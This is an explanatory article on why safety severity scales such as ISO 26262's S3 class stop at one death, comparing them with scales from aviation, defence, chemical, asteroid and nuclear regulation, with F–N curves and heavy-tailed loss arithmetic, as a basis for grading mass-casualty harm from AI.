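# Severity scales that stop at one death, and how to grade mass-casualty and irreversible harm from AI

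## What does the severity class in ISO 26262 measure, and why does it stop at one death?

A severity scale is a ranked list of classes for recording how bad a harm would be. The scale in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, runs from S0, for no injury, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. A crash that kills one person and a crash that kills forty are both rated S3, because the scale has no higher class. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now write severity scales too, for systems whose failures could in principle kill many more people than a road accident, or leave people unable to correct or shut down the system that caused the harm. The car scale is a useful place to start because its upper limit is low and each rating affects which engineering duties apply.

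A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as unintended braking. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and engineers rate it separately from how likely the harm is. Risk combines severity and likelihood, and *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines it the same way. Most severity scales are ordinal, meaning the classes are ranked but the steps between them have no fixed size. S3 is worse than S2, for example, but the scale doesn't show how much worse. The top class of a scale includes everything above its lower limit.

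### The four classes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 26262 in 2011 as an adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The standard covers functional safety, which means preventing harm caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. It doesn't address how well a system performs when nothing has failed. The rules for rating hazards are in Part 3, whose current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018).

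The table below gives the class descriptions from Automotive IQ's *Car safety*, a trade guide to the standard. The right-hand column gives the injury thresholds from Annex B of Part 3, as engineers usually quote them.

| Class | Description | Threshold on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | AIS 0, with less than a 10% chance of AIS 1–6 |
| S1 | Light to moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 1–6, short of S2 |
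| S2 | Severe to life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of AIS 3–6, short of S3 |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, and fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 5–6 |

Trauma researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), published by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine, to grade a single injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal, and at present untreatable). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, which works from the 2011 edition of the standard, says that the definitions in Annex B are informative, not binding, and leave much to the discretion of carmakers and their suppliers. A company may replace the AIS with other medical measures, such as the Maximum AIS, which records a person's worst injury, or the Injury Severity Score, which combines injuries to different parts of the same body. All of these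 measures describe one casualty, so an analyst can't use them to record a second.

The severity scale stops at a serious chance of one death, not a certain death. A fault qualifies for S3, the highest class, once the chance of a critical or maximal injury passes 10%, so a fault that the driver would usually survive can be in the same class as one that would always kill.

A note to the severity clause covers faults that endanger several people. As practitioners usually cite it, the analyst considers the harm to each person potentially at risk, whether driver, passenger, cyclist, pedestrian or occupant of another vehicle. The note contains no instruction to add these harms together, and whether the analyst combines them can change the rating of a fault that would otherwise fall below S3. Suppose that a steering fault gives each of 40 bus passengers a 2% chance of an AIS 5–6 injury and, for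 simplicity, that the chances are independent. An analyst who considers each passenger separately would rate the fault S2 at most, because 2% is well below the 10% threshold for S3. But the chance that at least one passenger suffers such an injury is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so an analyst who applies the threshold to the whole bus would rate the fault S3. Under either reading, once a fault is rated S3, additional victims don't change the rating. Anyone relying on the note's exact wording should check the full standard, which ISO sells.

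### How severity turns into engineering work

Severity is one of three ratings. Another is exposure, rated from E0 to E4, which is the likelihood that the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving at speed or crossing ice. Exposure depends on roads and driving habits, not on the component's failure rate. Electronic Design defines E3, medium probability, as 1% to 10% of average operating time, and notes that black ice on a bridge would be rated differently in Florida and Manitoba.

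Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or another road user can avoid the harm. At C2, at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid it, and at C3 fewer can. A car without a human driver has almost nobody to do this, so Electronic Design expected every safety-related component of such a car to be rated at the most demanding level, though passengers and bystanders may still be able to help.

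The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the safety work on a car function must be. It runs from A to D, with D the most stringent. Hazards below A are labeled QM, for quality management, and need only the care a manufacturer takes with any product. The level then passes down through the design. In a study of automated lane centering by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, analysts gave each hazard an ASIL and assigned the same ASIL to the safety goal for that hazard. If a goal covered several hazards, it took the strictest level among them. A higher ASIL means, for example, formal design inspections where a walkthrough would be enough at ASIL A.

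| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

As an informal shortcut for the whole table, engineers add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard rated S0, E0 or C0 needs no ASIL. The published examples agree with the shortcut. Automotive IQ puts S3, E4 and C3 at ASIL D and lowers the level by one for each one-step drop in a class, so a fatal and uncontrollable hazard in a very rare situation (3 + 1 + 3) gets A. Electronic Design rates a component with S3, E3 and C2, a sum of 8, at B.

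Because the classes are added, one step of severity moves the ASIL as far as one step of exposure. Neighbouring exposure classes differ by about a factor of ten in probability, so a rise from S2 to S3 counts as much as a roughly tenfold rise in how often the dangerous situation occurs. The ordinal labels don't show this equivalence. S3 is the highest severity class, so more harm than S3 covers doesn't raise the required rigour any further.

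### Three faults with the same rating

A braking fault that kills one driver, a steering fault in a bus that kills 40 people, and a faulty software update that disables a million cars at once, many of them on motorways, all get the same severity score of 3. If each fault occurs in an everyday driving situation (E4) and few drivers could recover from it (C3), each scores 3 + 4 + 3 and gets ASIL D. If the situation were less common (E3) and most drivers could cope (C2), all three would drop to ASIL B.

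The severity rating leaves out how many cars the update affects. An analyst considers one car that loses power at speed, finds that the occupants may die, and writes S3. If the update reached a million cars and only one in a thousand crashed fatally, it would cause a thousand fatal crashes, but the rating would still be S3. Under the usual account of the standard, analysts also leave the number of vehicles that carry the system out of the exposure rating, mainly so that a manufacturer cannot argue that a rare option poses little danger. The size of the fleet therefore has no effect on the ASIL through either rating. If the update instead stopped a million parked cars from starting, it would cause no direct injuries and be rated S0, even if some of the cars were ambulances.

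Buses are a harder case for the standard because they are now within its scope. According to ISO's guideline to the series, the first edition applied only to series-production passenger cars with a gross mass of up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 edition added requirements for trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles but kept the severity classes S0 to S3. ISO's table of contents for Part 3 includes a clause on how to handle the variety of trucks and buses in the risk assessment.

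The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center tried out the new edition on a generic 40-foot city bus. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) identified 18 vehicle-level hazards for driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control and automated docking at a stop. The team adapted the method to buses by including equipment that cars lack, such as passenger-door controls, and by allowing for standing and unbelted passengers and the many pedestrians and cyclists close by. They did not adapt it to account for the number of people on board.

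Severity and exposure were both higher for buses in hazards that involved pedestrians and cyclists. Having a trained professional driver improved controllability and largely offset this, so most hazards ended with about the same ASIL as in a car. Steering hazards were the exception, with ASIL C for the bus and B for the car. Becker and colleagues warned that the balance may fail at higher levels of automation, where no trained operator may be present. They also found that the 2018 edition gave no guidance on exposure for situations that are rare for the average car but routine for some buses, such as a railway crossing on a bus's daily route. A bus can therefore receive a stricter level than a car because its passengers stand or its route includes a railway crossing. Once a hazard is in S3, however, the level does not rise because forty people might die in a bus where one or two would die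 in a car.

### Why the scale stops there

The foreword and introduction to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 don't explain why the severity scale stops at one death. The reasons have to come from the scheme's design and from what it was meant to protect, based partly on the record and partly on inference.

ISO states in the introduction to the standard that ASILs determine which of its requirements apply, so as to avoid unreasonable residual risk. A severity class is therefore an input to a decision about engineering effort, and was not designed to forecast casualties. Since ASIL D is the most stringent level, a higher severity class would add no requirements for a hazard already rated ASIL D. This may be why the committee stopped at S3.

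The lack of a level above D can justify the ceiling for only one of the twelve combinations in the S3 rows, the one that already yields ASIL D. The other eleven need some other justification, because ten of them would move up a level if a fourth class added one more point to the sum. A fatal and uncontrollable hazard in a very rare situation, for example, would go from A to B. Counting victims would make a practical difference for hazards of this kind, which are rare but very large when they occur.

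A better explanation is that the first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. A passenger car carries a handful of people, and most fatal crashes kill one or two. An extra class for multiple deaths would have separated few hazards from one another, and analysts would have had to guess how many seats were taken and how heavy the traffic was. Electronic Design's account shows that the existing ratings already require many judgments, including which drivers belong in the 90% and what "usually" means. The weight limit is documented, but it is only a plausible inference that the committee left out the number of deaths because of it. This reason became much weaker in 2018, when the standard was extended to buses.

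The ceiling can also be read as an ethical position that a real chance of killing one person already warrants the fullest protection the standard can give, and that a driver alone in a car deserves as much care as a passenger on a full bus. The link to the AIS and the note about harm to each person at risk both fit this reading, but neither states it as a principle, so this reason is also inferred. It is a good argument for placing a single death in the top class, but not for treating forty deaths as no worse. The standard also departs from it, since a fatal hazard that is rare or easy to control can end at ASIL A or even QM.

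The million-car case falls outside the severity class because the analysis covers one vehicle at a time. Analysts at Volpe and NHTSA both worked from lists of vehicle-level hazards, which describe what one car or one bus does when a system fails. Those lists don't include an event that strikes a whole fleet in the same minute. Electronic Design describes ISO 26262 as a standard for goods of relatively low value and high volume, in contrast to the nuclear plants and drilling platforms for which IEC 61508 was meant. High volume is a reason to analyze a single unit as long as the units fail independently, but cars that receive the same software over the air on the same night may not.

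### The exception in automotive security

Engineers studying deliberate attacks ran into this limit before the first edition was published. EVITA, a European research project involving BMW, Bosch and Continental's brake division, among others, began in 2008 and aimed to protect the networks inside cars against tampering. Its analysts considered attackers with motives ranging from lower tolls to mass terrorism, and cars that would receive messages from other cars and the roadside. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009) started from the severity classes in the draft ISO 26262 and found them too narrow, because an attack could spread beyond a single vehicle and could harm people in ways other than injury.

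They gave each attack four severity ratings instead of one, for safety, privacy, money and the working of the vehicle, and they added a class 4. On the safety scale, class 3 covers life-threatening or fatal injuries, as S3 does, and class 4 covers the same injuries in multiple vehicles. Less serious injuries also move up one class when they occur in multiple vehicles, so severe injuries are class 2 in one vehicle and class 3 in several. The scale needed a new top class because a death in one vehicle was already in the old one.

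EVITA combined severity with controllability, on a scale of 1 to 4, and with the probability that an attack would succeed, on a scale of 1 to 5. The resulting risk level, from R0 upwards, set the priority of each security requirement. The extra severity class, class 4, comes out one risk level above class 3 in 19 of the 20 combinations of controllability and probability. In the remaining combination, both classes fall in the highest band, R7+, which Ruddle and colleagues reserved for risks that are unlikely to be acceptable to anyone.

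Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues work through an example in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, their later account of the method. An attacker tricks cars into braking when there is no danger. They rate the attack's severity 2 for safety, 0 for privacy, 0 for money, and 3 for its effect on the operation of vehicles. One way to carry it out is to fake a braking event in nearby traffic, which they rate 4 for probability of success. With controllability rated 2, the safety risk is level 4, and the operational risk is also level 4. The four separate severity ratings show an engineer that the attack's safety severity is moderate even though it could disrupt many vehicles.

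The EVITA scheme separates some of the three faults that ISO 26262 puts in the same class. A malicious version of the million-car update would reach class 4, while the braking fault would stay in class 3. The bus would also stay in class 3, because all forty deaths occur in one vehicle. Two cars with one death in each would rank higher than the bus. The severity table by Henniger and colleagues grades by number of vehicles, but so coarsely that two cars get the same class as a million. EVITA adds one class above the top of the ISO 26262 scale, and that class is also open-ended.

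The car industry later dropped EVITA's class 4, which sat above the single fatal crash. ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard that ISO and the engineering society SAE International published in 2021, has the same four kinds of impact as EVITA (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and grades each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety grades correspond to S0, S1, S2 and S3 in ISO 26262, so a fatal attack on one car and a fatal attack on a whole fleet both count as severe. Class 4 may have been dropped because a shared scale is convenient for companies whose safety and security teams must agree on the same hazard.

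### The third edition

ISO 26262 is under revision. ISO marked the 2018 text of Part 3 for revision in July 2024, and work on the new Part 3 began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. The part's title changes from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The entry mentions no change to the severity classes. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL named artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition needs to address and expected no release before 2027.

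That forecast still looks right. In its project notice for Part 8 of *Road vehicles*, ISO lists 14 October 2026 as the start of the twelve-week ballot on the draft international standard, in which national bodies vote and comment. It lists the same date for Part 5, on hardware. Parts of one series tend to move together, so Part 3 is probably on a similar timetable. If so, national bodies that want a class for multiple deaths, or a rule for faults that affect a whole fleet, have until about the first week of January 2027 to ask for one in that ballot.

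## How do other safety fields grade accidents that kill many people?

ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, which has separate classes for accidents that kill one person, several people and very many people. National bodies that want a class for multiple deaths in ISO 26262 could borrow one from IEC 61508. Aviation regulators start their top class at two deaths. British chemical regulators have used a method with no top class, which estimates how often accidents of every size are likely to happen.

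### The parent standard

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. Engineers give each system a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each step up cuts the permitted probability of failure by a factor of ten. They can choose the level with a risk graph, a decision tree that branches first on the severity of the accident. A late draft of Part 5 (IEC, 1997) illustrates the method with four severity classes.

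| Class | Wording | Strictest result on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Minor injury | No special safety requirements |
| C2 | Serious permanent injury to one or more persons; death to one person | SIL 3 |
| C3 | Death to several people | SIL 4 |
| C4 | Very many people killed | One electronic system is not sufficient |

The analyst then considers how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could escape, and how likely the accident is without the electronic system. All three affect the result for a single death. For several deaths, the graph leaves out the chance of escape. For very many deaths (C4), it also leaves out how often people are in the danger zone, so a plant can't get a lower requirement because the area is usually empty. Even a very unlikely C4 accident requires SIL 3, the same level as the worst case for a single death. If a C4 accident is fairly likely, one electronic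 system is not sufficient at any level, and the designer must also add other protection, such as a relief valve or a blast wall.

One explanation for why ISO 26262 stops at S3 is that a higher class would add nothing for a hazard already rated ASIL D, its highest level. The IEC 61508 example weakens this explanation. IEC 61508 also has a highest level, SIL 4, but the extra class in the example still changes the design by requiring a second means of protection.

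Another example in the draft is a table of severity against frequency, in which a single death can count as critical and the next class up is catastrophic. The two classes have different outcomes in only two of the six frequency rows. Frequent accidents are intolerable in both classes, and "improbable" ones are tolerable on the same terms. An improbable disaster is therefore treated the same as an improbable single death, although an extra class might have been most useful for distinguishing those two cases.

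IEC offered all of this as illustration. It put no numbers on "several" and "very many", and each industry was to define its own classes, so the car committee was free to leave out the upper ones. In the second edition, IEC (2010) still described the annexes on these methods as simplified and not definitive, and the risk graph is in an annex marked informative.

### Airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large airplanes against a scale of five failure classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for manufacturers, gives no probability limit for the lowest class, "no safety effect". The limits for the other four are as follows.

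| Class | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly including injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of persons | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

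A note in the circular defines multiple fatalities as two or more. On a strict reading, the hazardous class therefore allows only one death, despite the words "small number". A failure also counts as catastrophic if it kills or incapacitates the pilots or, in most cases, if it prevents continued safe flight and landing.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure to accident statistics. The original aim was less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each condition gets a hundredth of that total. It doesn't include the number of passengers, so the target is the same for a 50-seat jet as for a 500-seat one.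 The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

A failure that kills two people and one that kills 500 are therefore in the same class. This probably matters little for the FAA, because failures that bring down an airliner tend to kill many of the people aboard, and the number of seats limits how many that can be. Moving into the top class also cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100, while moving from S2 to S3 in a car has a roughly tenfold effect.

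### Military systems

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which contractors use to classify hazards, starts its top category at one death, as the car standard does, although it covers warships and missiles. As safety engineers usually quote it, this "catastrophic" category covers any one of death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of at least $10 million. An accident that kills one technician is therefore in the same category as one that sinks a ship with its crew, or a spill that permanently poisons a bay without hurting anyone. The label alone doesn't show which kind of harm the analyst had in mind.

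The foreword to revision E lists higher dollar values among the changes to the severity descriptions, but the department left the threshold for deaths at one. The critical category, below the top one, includes injuries that put at least three people in hospital. The Naval Safety Command uses a similar scale for accidents that have already happened. It grades a mishap as Class B if three or more people are hospitalized, and as Class A if at least one person dies, an aircraft is destroyed or damage reaches $2.5 million. On both scales, deaths after the first don't raise the grade, although the number of people injured can.

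### F–N curves

A severity class describes a single accident, but a chemical plant can have accidents of many sizes. The same plant is also more dangerous beside a town than on an empty coast. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees such plants under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. According to its *COMAH Safety Reports*, identical installations in different surroundings have the same hazard range but different severity.

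HSE sets limits for both individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. HSE's 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, puts the upper limit for a member of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year. Societal risk relates the frequency of accidents to the number of people they harm. If 10,000 more people move in next door to a resident, societal risk rises, but the resident's individual risk stays the same.

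An F–N curve is a graph of societal risk. To draw one, an analyst first lists the accidents a site could have, with the deaths and the yearly frequency of each. Suppose an invented plant has three:

- a fire that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years
- an explosion that kills 60 once in 10,000 years
- a toxic cloud that kills 200 once in 50,000 years

The analyst then adds up the frequencies, starting with the largest accident. Only the cloud kills 200 or more people, so the first total is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The cloud and the explosion both kill 60 or more, which gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. All three accidents kill 10 or more, which gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. Finally, the analyst plots each total (F) against the number of deaths (N), normally with logarithmic scales on both axes. The resulting line steps down to the right, and the horizontal axis can extend to any number of deaths.

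HSE's criterion is a single point on this graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The invented plant meets the criterion, with an estimated frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. HSE based the criterion on a political judgment about an existing risk. After reports on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk remaining after improvements was just tolerable. HSE cautions that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

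A point sets the limit for only one size of accident, so a line is needed to cover the others. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE assumed a line with a slope of −1 through its 50-death point, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable".) The Netherlands formerly had a steeper line. Engineers usually state it as a limit of 10⁻³/N² a year on the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, for N of 10 or more, which means that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

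The table below shows the results of both rules. The middle column uses a proportional rule that starts from the Dutch value at 10 deaths, to isolate the effect of the slope.

| Deaths (N or more) | Dutch rule, 10⁻³/N² | Proportional rule, 10⁻⁴/N | HSE's point extended, 10⁻²/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000 years) | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000 years) | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000 years) |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million years) | 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1 million years) | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000 years) |
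| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ (1 in 1 billion years) | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million years) | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000 years) |

At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch rule is 100 times stricter than the proportional rule and 10,000 times stricter than the British line. The invented plant is below the British line at all three steps of its curve, but it would exceed the Dutch line by a factor of 62 at 10 deaths and 800 at 200 deaths. The two lines are not quite comparable, because HSE's line marks where risk becomes intolerable, and operators below it must still reduce their risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Still, TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a consultancy's guide, calls the variation among regulators especially wide.

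### Is one accident that kills 100 worse than 100 that kill one?

The slope of the line depends on whether one large accident should count the same as several small ones that kill as many people in total. With a slope of −1, they count the same. Under the Dutch rule, deaths count by their square, so one accident that kills 100 people weighs as much as 100 accidents that kill 10 each, even though the smaller accidents kill 1,000 people in total.

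People who favour extra weight for large accidents point to effects beyond the deaths. HSE's COMAH guidance mentions public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. HSE quotes the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw it, as wanting decisions about the cost of safety measures to reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A disaster can also fill every hospital in a region or destroy a whole community, which the same number of scattered deaths would not do.

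Another reason for a steep line is that estimates for large accidents are unreliable. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* points out that probabilistic safety analysis, which assigns probabilities to accident scenarios, predicts events poorly and underrates incidents that cascade into larger failures. If analysts tend to underestimate how often disasters happen, a stricter limit gives some protection against their error. This reason would apply even if every death counted equally.

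The main objection to giving disasters extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can remove only one of two hazards. One kills 10 people once in 10,000 years, and the other kills 100 people once in a million years. Each is ten times over the Dutch limit, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other. The smaller accident causes 0.001 deaths a year on average and the larger one 0.0001, so removing the smaller one saves ten times as many lives.

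HSE moved towards this view in its COMAH guidance. It reported that researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and it told inspectors to rely instead on the expected number of deaths, known as potential loss of life. For the invented plant this is 10/2,000 + 60/10,000 + 200/50,000, or 0.015 deaths a year. Unlike the curve, this single figure doesn't show how often accidents of each size happen. A plant that killed 15,000 people once in a million years would also score 0.015.

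It seems better to count each death equally, consider the whole curve, and argue openly for any extra caution, because an exponent of 2 combines allowances for social disruption and for doubt about the estimates in one number. In practice, having a slope matters more than which slope is chosen. Even the proportional rule requires an accident with 1,000 deaths to be 100 times rarer than one with 10. The S3 class would be a flat line on the same axes from one death upwards.

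### The Torino scale for asteroids

An asteroid impact could kill nobody or threaten everyone, so astronomers needed a way to explain to the public what a newly found object might do. In 1999, the International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. According to NASA's *Torino Scale*, the top three levels are for collisions that are certain to happen.

| Level | Consequence of the collision | Average frequency |
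|---|---|---|
| 8 | Localized destruction | Once per 50 years to once per several thousand years |
| 9 | Unprecedented regional devastation | Once per 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 10 | Global climatic catastrophe that may threaten civilization | Once per 100,000 years or less often |

The grades describe the extent of the destruction and leave out the number of deaths, which would depend on where the object landed. They can therefore be used before anyone can predict the point of impact.

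The Torino number, however, combines consequence with likelihood, so it does not measure severity alone. A small object that is certain to cause local destruction rates 8, while a large object that might cause a global catastrophe rates only 6 or 7, even though it could do more damage. Level 10 also has no upper limit, so an impact that ended industrial civilization but left survivors would get the same rating as one that killed everyone.

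### Chernobyl and Fukushima on the nuclear event scale

A scale saturates when outcomes of very different size all fall into its top class. Nuclear power has a well-documented case in the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with level 0 for events of no safety significance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes levels 1 to 3 as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency first convened the scale's designers in 1989. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2008) gives the scale's purpose as putting the safety significance of an event into proper perspective.

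India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board reproduces the scale's class descriptions in its *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. Level 7 is a major release with "widespread health and environmental effects" that require planned and extended countermeasures. The examples are Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

The upper levels of INES depend partly on how much radioactivity escapes into the air. Analysts convert the release to the equivalent amount of iodine-131, measured in terabecquerels (TBq). The boundaries rise tenfold at each step, from about 500 TBq between levels 4 and 5 to about 50,000 TBq between levels 6 and 7, with no boundary above that. Soon after the Fukushima accident, the geophysicist David Smythe criticized this ceiling in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale for quantification of severe and catastrophic events* (2011). He put the release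 from Chernobyl at 5.2 million TBq, about 100 times the level 7 threshold, and that from Fukushima at 1.592 million TBq, about 32 times the threshold.

The Fukushima figure is at the high end of the estimates collected in Smythe's *Appendix* (2011), the lowest of which is 630,000 TBq. Depending on the estimate, Chernobyl released between three and eight times as much as Fukushima. If the scale's tenfold steps had continued, Fukushima would be at level 8 on any of these estimates and Chernobyl would be just inside level 9.

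Smythe proposed a magnitude modelled on the one for earthquakes:

M = log₁₀(20R)

Here R is the release in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 aligns the magnitudes with the existing levels, so that a release of 500 TBq, the top of level 4, gives log₁₀(10,000), or 4.0. Chernobyl scores 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5, or 7.1 on the lowest estimate. The magnitude has no maximum, so a release ten times the size of Chernobyl's would score 9.0.

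He then counted how many accidents in the previous 60 years had reached or exceeded each magnitude. The result is like an F–N curve with radioactivity in place of deaths. Among the 33 accidents for which he could estimate a release, none fell between magnitudes 5.2 and 7.3, and four were above that gap: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The INES levels for the same accidents form an almost straight line with no gap. Smythe concluded that an accident approaching magnitude 5 is likely to escalate into a catastrophe, and that accidents of magnitude 7 or more should occur every 12 to 15 years. Level 7 accidents on INES had occurred once in 30 years.

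The evidence is weaker for the gap than for the saturation. Estimates for Kyshtym run from 74,000 to 1.85 million TBq, and the lowest would put it at magnitude 6.2, inside the gap. For Three Mile Island, which INES rates at level 5, Smythe used ten times the official figure because he believed the authorities had underreported the release. By most accounts that release was also mainly noble gases, which do little harm relative to their radioactivity. Smythe discounted these gases in his estimate for a 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan. Without Three Mile Island, his list has three very large accidents in 60 years, or one every 20 years.

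Chernobyl and Fukushima are enough to show that INES level 7 covers releases of quite different sizes, but a magnitude based on the release leaves out the effects on people, which INES includes. Smythe acknowledged that his magnitude doesn't predict radiation doses or other effects, just as an earthquake's magnitude doesn't necessarily indicate the damage. The number of people harmed also depends on the weather, the speed of evacuation and how many people are downwind. A regulator who adopted the magnitude would still need a separate scale for harm, and Smythe recommended one based on the dose at a given place and time.

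### Where the extra classes appear

Most of the scales that go beyond a single death come from fields where one event can kill many people. A process plant can poison a town and an asteroid can devastate a region, and the scales' designers wanted to distinguish such events from smaller ones. The airliner scale has its top class at two deaths, which suits aircraft that carry a few hundred people at most.

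The size of the possible accident doesn't fully explain where a scale stops, though. MIL-STD-882E applies to weapons that could kill thousands, yet its top category starts at one death. ISO 26262 added no severity class when its scope expanded to include buses. A scale gains classes only when a committee decides to add them, and a committee can widen a standard's scope without reconsidering its severity table.

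## What does a top class with no upper limit conceal?

A top class with no upper limit conceals how much worse one disaster could be than another. Chernobyl and Fukushima, for example, are both level 7 on the nuclear event scale. The missing information matters more because engineers and regulators use severity classes to rank hazards as well as to keep records. When two hazards both fall in the top class, the smaller risk can be ranked above the larger one.

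### Two hazards in the same class

A hazard in the top class has the same class number for any number of deaths. If the other ratings don't change, any score that depends on the class number also stays the same, whether the analyst adds the ratings, multiplies them or looks them up in a table.

Consider two invented hazards and the expected toll of each, in deaths per year.

| Hazard | Deaths | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
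|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

B's expected toll is 1,000 times A's. But if the top class starts at one death, A and B get the same severity rating. Likelihood then decides the order, so A ranks first, and it would still rank first if B killed everyone on Earth.

A chance of 1 in a million a year is hard to estimate, and an analyst might distrust the figure. But it would have to be more than 1,000 times too high for A to have the greater expected toll, and the ranking that puts A first relies on the same figure.

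Larger accidents are usually rarer, and whether a ranking by likelihood is correct within the top class depends on how much rarer. If accidents ten times as large are always more than ten times as rare, the expected toll falls as accidents get larger, and the ranking is correct. If they are always less than ten times as rare, the expected toll rises with size, and the ranking puts every pair of top-class hazards in the wrong order. It misorders A and B for this reason, since B is a million times larger than A but only a thousand times rarer.

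The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which grades impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, puts two very different hazards in the same cell of its matrix. The new edition raised the failure of water infrastructure to impact 5, catastrophic, the same score as a future pandemic, and both have a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The impact score covers essential services and the economy as well as human welfare, so a 5 may be right for both, but a reader of the matrix can't tell which would do more harm.

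### When a few events carry much of the toll

One hazard can also lead to accidents of very different sizes. Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for a large share of the total. How much an open top class conceals depends on the shape of the tail.

Suppose a top class starts at 1 million deaths and, among the events in it, the chance of at least N deaths is proportional to 1/N, up to a world population of 8.2 billion. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate for AI or any other hazard.

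The chance that a top-class event kills at least N people is then about 10⁶/N, so nine events in ten kill fewer than 10 million. The density of events at size N is the rate at which this chance falls, or 10⁶/N². Multiplying the density by N and integrating from a lower size L to an upper size U gives that band's contribution to the mean:

∫ N × (10⁶/N²) dN = 10⁶ × ln(U/L)

The result depends only on the ratio of U to L, so every tenfold band contributes 10⁶ × ln 10, or about 2.3 million deaths. The bands contribute equally because each one's events are ten times as large as those in the band below and ten times as rare. The last band is slightly narrower and contributes 2.1 million.

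| Deaths in the event | Share of events | Contribution to the mean | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 90% | 2.3 million | 26% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 9% | 2.3 million | 26% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.9% | 2.3 million | 26% |
| 1 billion to 8.2 billion | 0.09% | 2.1 million | 23% |

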